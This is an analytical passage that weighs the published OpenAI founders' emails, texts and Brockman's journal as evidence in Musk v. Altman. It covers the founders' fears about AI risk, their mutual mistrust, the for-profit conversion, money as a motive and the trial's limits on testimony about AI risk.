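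Altman and Musk said publicly that they feared catastrophe before OpenAI existed, and OpenAI later wrote on its website about "the possibility of existential risk". The table gives little support to the idea that the founders hid this fear.

The founders said less in public about how soon AGI might arrive. In private, Sutskever had spoken of as little as four years and Brockman of ten or less, but in its Charter OpenAI described the timeline as uncertain. On 23 April, about two weeks after the Charter was published, Zilis told Musk that the Dota program's rapid improvement was making people inside OpenAI worry that AGI would come sooner than they had thought. "Uncertain" was accurate and probably the most defensible word to publish, but it conveyed none of that worry.

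Some of the founders' franker conversations probably left no record. In December 2018 Altman offered to discuss fundraising and hardware with Musk but preferred "not to put either of those in email". One reader of *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* commented that powerful people talk about power by phone to avoid a paper trail, and that they rarely discuss ethics. Another thought this was overstated, since Musk and Altman had both read Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and had each met him in 2015. The fact that Altman's emails don't mention extinction is therefore weak evidence about what he told Musk in person.

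### Whether they exaggerated

Nobody mocks the danger in the published emails, as a founder might have done in private if he had exaggerated it in public to attract staff and money. Altman's first blog post is also hard to explain as marketing for OpenAI, because he wrote it before he proposed the laboratory. Musk had already given away $10 million by then.

The founders' behaviour fits sincere fear about as well as it fits salesmanship. The better argument that they exaggerated the risk is that they asked for more chips, more staff and faster results while saying AGI might kill everyone. But they also believed that someone would build it regardless, and a frightened person who believed that might well join the race. Brockman's clearest overstatement in the correspondence was his reassurance to Musk that OpenAI could broadly solve safety in three years.

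### What they left out

The founders talked publicly about concentration of power. Altman told Steven Levy in their interview that he wanted AI to be available to everyone and not to "a single entity that is a million times more powerful than any human", according to Elektor's *OpenAI*. He did not make clear whether the entity was a company or the AI itself. In his statement for Dowd, Musk said explicitly that no company or person should control AI. In its Charter, OpenAI promised not to enable uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power".

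The founders saw the same danger in themselves, but the public did not hear this. In September 2017, two of them told a third that he might become a dictator through the company they were planning. When OpenAI announced its capped-profit company in 2019, it warned that AGI could cause rapid, harmful change through machines with badly specified goals, malicious people who subvert a system, or an out-of-control economy that grows without improving anyone's life. It did not list the risk of harm from a system's owners using it as they intend.

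The founders had a reasonable excuse for some of this silence. Few founders publish their negotiations, and the plan that alarmed Brockman and Sutskever had been abandoned by the end of September. OpenAI also set rules for its 2019 company that restricted which directors could hold a stake and which could vote on conflicts with the mission. Still, OpenAI was asking to be trusted with AGI because of who was in charge, and its founders had recently found that they did not trust one another with it. When Musk left in February 2018, the public heard about a possible conflict of interest with Tesla. Employees at the meeting learned that he also doubted OpenAI's path, but nobody outside learned that the four had argued about who would control AGI.

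## Mistrust, motives and the limits of the emails as evidence

Brockman and Sutskever addressed part of their September 2017 letter to Altman. They told him that he had always had an answer when they were stuck, but that they couldn't fully trust his judgement "because we don't understand your cost function". In machine learning, a cost function is the quantity a system is trained to make as small as possible, so they were telling Altman that they couldn't work out what he wanted.

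Sutskever and Brockman told Altman that they did not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and that the reasons he gave had changed. "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" they asked. "How does it connect to your political goals?" They expected AGI to give its owner enormous power, so it was natural to ask whether he wanted it for its own sake or to further other goals.

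In the last part of the letter, Brockman and Sutskever admitted that the hope of financial return had swayed them. They also wrote, "We did not speak our full truth during the negotiation". They had kept quiet because they were afraid of damaging the relationship or losing Musk and Altman as partners. They asked all four founders to meet that day.

### The next two days

Musk ended the talks within minutes. Altman replied in one line at 9:17 the next morning, "i remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" This addressed Musk's threat to stop funding OpenAI, but not the questions about Altman. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* contains no answer to those questions.

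On 22 September Zilis spoke to Altman and reported to Musk that Altman had "lost a lot of trust with Greg and Ilya". The rest of her summary suggests that he trusted them less, although the phrase could also mean that they trusted him less. Altman thought their messages had been inconsistent and sometimes childish. He had told them he would step away for ten days to work out how much he could trust them and wanted to work with them. It also bothered him that they had kept the whole staff informed during the talks, which he thought was a distraction.

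Altman presumably knew that Zilis would pass this on to Musk, who was angry with the same two men, so he may have criticized them more harshly to her than he would have to their faces. But his ten-day absence went further than criticism, and Zilis had no obvious reason to make it up.

### Brockman's notes with and without their context

The fragments of Brockman's journal in Musk's court filing read differently alongside the longer passages OpenAI published in January 2026. The first row below comes from notes of a September 2017 call, and the others are from the journal.

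| Words in Musk's filing | Words next to them in the notes |
|---|---|
| Musk wanted an "essentially" philanthropic endeavour | It would also be a "B-corp or C-corp or something" |
| "conclusion is we truly want the b-corp" | "it's not super clear how we get there" |
| "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit" | "statement must be, right now we have these concerns" |
| "still wanting to do the for profit" | "just without him" |
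| "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him" | Musk was "super supportive of us trying" to raise donations |

A C-corp is an ordinary American company, so Musk was looking for a business structure himself. Brockman thought Musk could fairly complain that his co-founders still wanted a for-profit "just without him", which is a different complaint from being tricked into giving to a business.

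The lawyers' short version also influenced the court. FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) reproduces the 15 January ruling that sent the case to trial. In her account of the facts, Judge Gonzalez Rogers wrote that Musk insisted throughout the 2017 discussions that OpenAI remain a "philanthropic endeavor". She mentioned his Tesla proposal but not his own B-corp. OpenAI published the full sentence the day after the ruling.

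The line about not being committed to the non-profit is the hardest to interpret. Brockman wrote that if they said they were committed and were "doing b-corp" three months later, "then it was a lie". In context, he is working out what he can honestly say, though the line sounds like a confession when read alone. He settles on telling Musk that they have concerns and want to see how much money they can raise. Someone planning a lie would have had little reason to reject the false statement. Elsewhere in the notes, he recorded that they had told Musk they wanted to get more results in the non-profit "and to fundraise there".

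But six weeks earlier Brockman had let Zilis tell Musk that he wanted to continue with the non-profit. If he already preferred a B-corp then, his moral concerns came late. He also wrote of Musk in November that "the true answer is that we want him out". His remark that converting to a B-corp without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt" reads just as badly in context. Sixteen months later OpenAI announced a for-profit company without Musk.

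OpenAI can reply that Musk had resigned by then, that the non-profit still controlled the new company, and that Musk turned down an offer of shares in it. These are real differences from the conversion Brockman condemned. But his note makes no exception for Musk leaving first, and he had wanted Musk to leave.

### What OpenAI left out

OpenAI's longer passages also have cuts. The marked gap in the November entry comes directly after Brockman's sentence about not having been honest with Musk. Another extract ends where Brockman writes that it isn't clear how they get to the B-corp. PC Gamer's *I read every document in the Musk vs Altman case* quotes more of that note, in which Brockman added that they could always quit and that one "sad outcome" would be to "wind down" the non-profit. He hoped this would not be necessary, and thought they would need to do it only if Musk blocked the B-corp.

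OpenAI's post also omits a note Brockman wrote a few days later, which the judge quoted. Under the heading "our plan", he wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions" and that perhaps they should "flip to a for profit". Anyone who read only OpenAI's post would think he was worried mostly about honesty and fundraising.

OpenAI added emphasis to the notes in red and inserted commentary between them. In one comment, it overstates the case by saying that Musk agreed in 2017 to "the exact structure OpenAI has today". Musk said only that the non-profit should exist "in some form", and his board plan gave it no seat, whereas OpenAI says that its non-profit now controls the business.

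### Whether Musk was deceived

Musk's lawyers alleged promissory fraud, which means making a promise without intending to keep it. They said he had donated on the condition that OpenAI remain a non-profit and be open source. In their account, Altman and Brockman reassured him in late 2017 and early 2018 while secretly planning a for-profit. Their evidence included Altman's one-line email. According to Reuters, Musk testified that he knew about the early for-profit discussions but that Altman had reassured him. Musk kept paying for OpenAI's office until September 2020, spending almost $10 million on it after he left the board.

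The lawyers also argued that OpenAI changed gradually and told Musk too little about it. The draft announcement he received in March 2019 disclosed that returns were capped and that the new company employed most of the staff. But the judge found no evidence that Altman had told him OpenAI had moved "substantially all" of its assets out of the non-profit, or that Musk knew the details of the profit cap. Under the cap, investors would receive more than $250 billion in total before the non-profit got its share.

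OpenAI maintains that "No one ever lied to Elon". In October 2017 Musk wanted Brockman and Sutskever to commit to the non-profit on his terms, and they feared being stuck in a charity that could not raise enough money while he built a competitor at Tesla. OpenAI says they did not accept because they thought it would be deceptive to do so and then convert the non-profit. It also says they asked Zilis whether a B-corp with Musk was still possible, and she told them it might be possible in six to nine months. Musk later called the for-profit's failure a happy accident because, he said, it could never have raised enough money.

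At the trial, OpenAI's lawyer asked Altman whether Musk had opposed a for-profit. "Quite the opposite," Altman said, according to DW. Lopatto (2026) reported that Birchall, Musk's money manager, had seen OpenAI's for-profit term sheet and described it to Zilis as "pretty plain vanilla."

The only court ruling on the evidence of deception came before the trial, when the judge wrote that Brockman's notes "could be read to suggest" that he intended to deceive. OpenAI had asked for summary judgment, which ends a claim without a trial if the evidence leaves nothing for a jury to decide. When considering such a request, a judge must read disputed evidence in favour of the side opposing it, here Musk. The blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026) noted that other readings were possible, "some perhaps innocuous".

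Both sides overstated what the ruling meant. Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff said it confirmed "substantial evidence" of knowingly false assurances, while OpenAI continued to call the lawsuit baseless, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026) reported. The jury then decided the case on timing, "essentially on a technicality" as The Philadelphia Inquirer put it, without deciding whether the assurances were knowingly false.

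The published documents support a narrower complaint than fraud. Musk knew that a for-profit was possible because he had tried to create one. PC Gamer reports that the others raised the B-corp with him again in December 2017, though less forcefully than Brockman had put it in his notes. They apparently hid from him how much they wanted it, and that they wanted it without him. Brockman himself recognised that this was less than candid, but hiding a preference is different from breaking a promise. By 25 March 2018 Zilis had told Musk about the plan to offer investors a capped return.

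Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, was outside the quarrel but also wondered about the donors that month. After Altman shared his plans for a commercial venture with Microsoft, Scott wrote to colleagues, "I wonder if the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans?" He couldn't imagine that they had funded an open effort to gather talent so that others could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back". Scott had no reason in 2018 to help Musk win a lawsuit. His email shows that the plan looked odd to an informed outsider, but he evidently did not know whether the donors were aware of it.

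### Money as a motive

In his best-known note, written during the negotiations with Musk, Brockman asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He also called this "the only chance we have to get out from Elon" and doubted that Musk was the "glorious leader" he would choose. He thought accepting Musk's terms would ruin both "our ability to choose" and "the economics".

At the trial, Brockman testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked Brockman why he had not given most of it to the non-profit. Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* recounts that Molo also asked whether "it takes $30 billion to get you out of bed in the morning". Brockman said his first goal had always been the mission.

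The note is good evidence that Brockman wanted to be rich, and he and Sutskever had already admitted to Musk and Altman that money had influenced them. This doesn't show that their fear of an AGI dictatorship was a pretext. In another journal entry, Brockman asked whether they really wanted to be "the people who bring elon to control of the AGI", then listed what Musk offered, including fame, resources and good judgement about what to work on. Since he wrote this for himself, it is better evidence than the letter that the worry was sincere. Refusing Musk a majority in 2017 also served both motives, because it denied him control and left more shares for everyone else.

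Altman told Musk in August 2018 that he did not expect to take any equity in the new company. "I'm not doing this for the money anyway," he wrote, and he liked the idea of being "completely unconflicted". He said he might want shares if OpenAI turned out to be building something valuable that was not AGI. In October 2022 he told Musk that he had never had any equity, which suggests that money was not his main motive.

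But Brockman and Sutskever had asked Altman about the chief executive's title and his political goals, not about money. Someone who wants power doesn't need shares if he runs the company, and Altman was chief executive by March 2019.

Musk's motives are no easier to isolate. According to the Associated Press, he testified that he could have founded OpenAI as a business and "deliberately chose" not to, "for the public good". He gave OpenAI $38 million and got no shares. OpenAI says he also treated it as a resource for his companies, and that in early 2017 he asked it to send a team to help fix Tesla's Autopilot. Sutskever, Brockman and Karpathy were among those who spent significant time on it, and Musk then hired Karpathy.

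### Sutskever and Murati on Altman's honesty

In May 2026 Sutskever testified about the document in which he had accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He confirmed that Altman had undermined executives and set them against one another. He said such conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe AGI.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said in a video deposition that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she said "no".

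Altman disagreed with this portrayal, telling the jury, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Associated Press, *OpenAI chief Sam Altman makes a high-stakes appearance in his court bout*, 2026).

Sutskever and Murati both run AI companies that compete with OpenAI, so they have some interest in its chief executive looking bad. But Sutskever also owns OpenAI shares, which give him a reason to protect the company. He wrote down his accusations in 2023, well before this lawsuit, so he is unlikely to have invented them for the trial.

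The 2017 letter differs from the 2023 document, though Sutskever had a hand in both. In 2017 he and Brockman said they did not understand Altman's motives, but they did not accuse him of lying. They also praised him for standing up to Musk. Sutskever also criticized Musk on the witness stand, saying that his push for a controlling stake "just felt aggressive to me". The testimony about Altman concerns how he ran OpenAI years later, so it is only weak evidence of what he intended when he wrote that he was enthusiastic about the non-profit.

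### What the documents can and cannot prove

The emails are strongest as evidence of who told whom what, and when. They show, for example, that Altman sent Musk the term sheet on 31 August 2018, regardless of how anyone remembers that summer. They are much weaker evidence of what Musk thought of it, because he didn't reply.

A message can also be more carefully prepared than it looks. On 23 October 2022 Musk texted Altman that OpenAI's $20 billion valuation was "a bait and switch". Altman's reply begins "I agree this feels bad" and sounds spontaneous, but he had sent Musk's text to Zilis that morning and asked what she suggested. She advised him not to reply immediately. Thirteen hours later he sent her a draft, then texted Musk without waiting for her comments because she was asleep. Only the release of his messages to Zilis revealed this, and similar exchanges may have preceded other emails.

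A private journal avoids this problem, but people also use journals to try out ideas. On 6 November Brockman wrote that they wanted Musk out. In the same entry he recorded Sutskever's feeling that "we morally should not be kicking elon out", and wrote that a meeting with Musk had gone as well as it could. A lawyer can quote any of these as Brockman's real view, but none of them was a decision, and OpenAI did not remove Musk from the board.

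The journal also makes Brockman look greedier and more conflicted than the others, partly because no comparable diary by Musk or Altman has come out. Much of Brockman's journal was still under seal when the judge quoted it, so its most damaging lines may not be typical of him.

Dates and authors are sometimes uncertain too. The judge dated the $1 billion note to September 2017, but PC Gamer describes it as an unattributed document from August. The website also quotes an undated text that says "Being the Kings of AI is not so bad". It treats Altman as the writer and guesses that the text is from 2018. The quote is weak evidence about anyone because its author and date are uncertain.

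### How outsiders read them

When the court exhibits came out in November 2024, Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* focused on the letter's questions to Altman, a natural choice a year after the board had dismissed him over his candour. The article treated the letter as evidence that two colleagues had serious concerns about him as early as 2017, but it also quoted their objections to Musk.

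PC Gamer's Rich Stanton went through the trial documents in 2026 and reluctantly concluded that Musk "really does seem to have a point". He thought Musk had been sincere about the non-profit and that Brockman's notes showed the others had not been. He sided with OpenAI only on Musk's demand for control. Stanton's article is useful because he quotes passages that OpenAI left out, but it doesn't mention Musk's own B-corp, the main difficulty for Stanton's conclusion. He admits he skimmed some of the business registrations.

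Forum commenters have been harsher. One took the $1 billion line as a blatant admission of fraud. It isn't one, because wanting to be rich doesn't deceive anyone. Semafor's technology editor thought "everybody lost", because the emails, texts and diary entries embarrassed everyone involved and fed public anger at AI.

### What the jury heard about AI risk

Fear of catastrophe was part of the founders' case for OpenAI, but the judge kept most of that subject out of the trial. At a hearing in March 2026, OpenAI tried to block testimony by Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist whom Musk's side had hired as an expert. Its lawyer said Russell put the chance of an existential disaster from AGI at 1 to 3 percent a year for ten years. That compounds to roughly 10 to 26 percent over the decade. The lawyer argued that the figure had no scientific basis and might make jurors afraid for their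 families, Local News Matters reported.

The judge let Russell testify but told the lawyers on 30 April that he could not discuss "extinction" or "catastrophe" scenarios, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026). "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," she said. According to TechRadar, when Molo protested that "we all could die as a result of artificial intelligence", she called it ironic that his client was building a company in the same field.

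Jurors still heard some of it, including Musk's warning that AI could kill everyone. Russell described discrimination, job losses, misinformation and chatbot users who had developed psychosis. He also said the "winner take all" struggle over AGI was itself a threat to humanity. eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s ‘Tension’ Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* (2026) judged that his testimony gave the jury a serious way to think about competition over AGI but did not by itself show that OpenAI had broken the law.

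The restriction was reasonable, because the lawyers could not settle whether Altman had broken a promise to a donor by showing that AI was dangerous. But it also gave them little reason to look for emails about safety. They needed documents about donations, shares and what Musk knew, which make up most of the trial record. The founders may therefore have discussed safety far more than the exhibits show.
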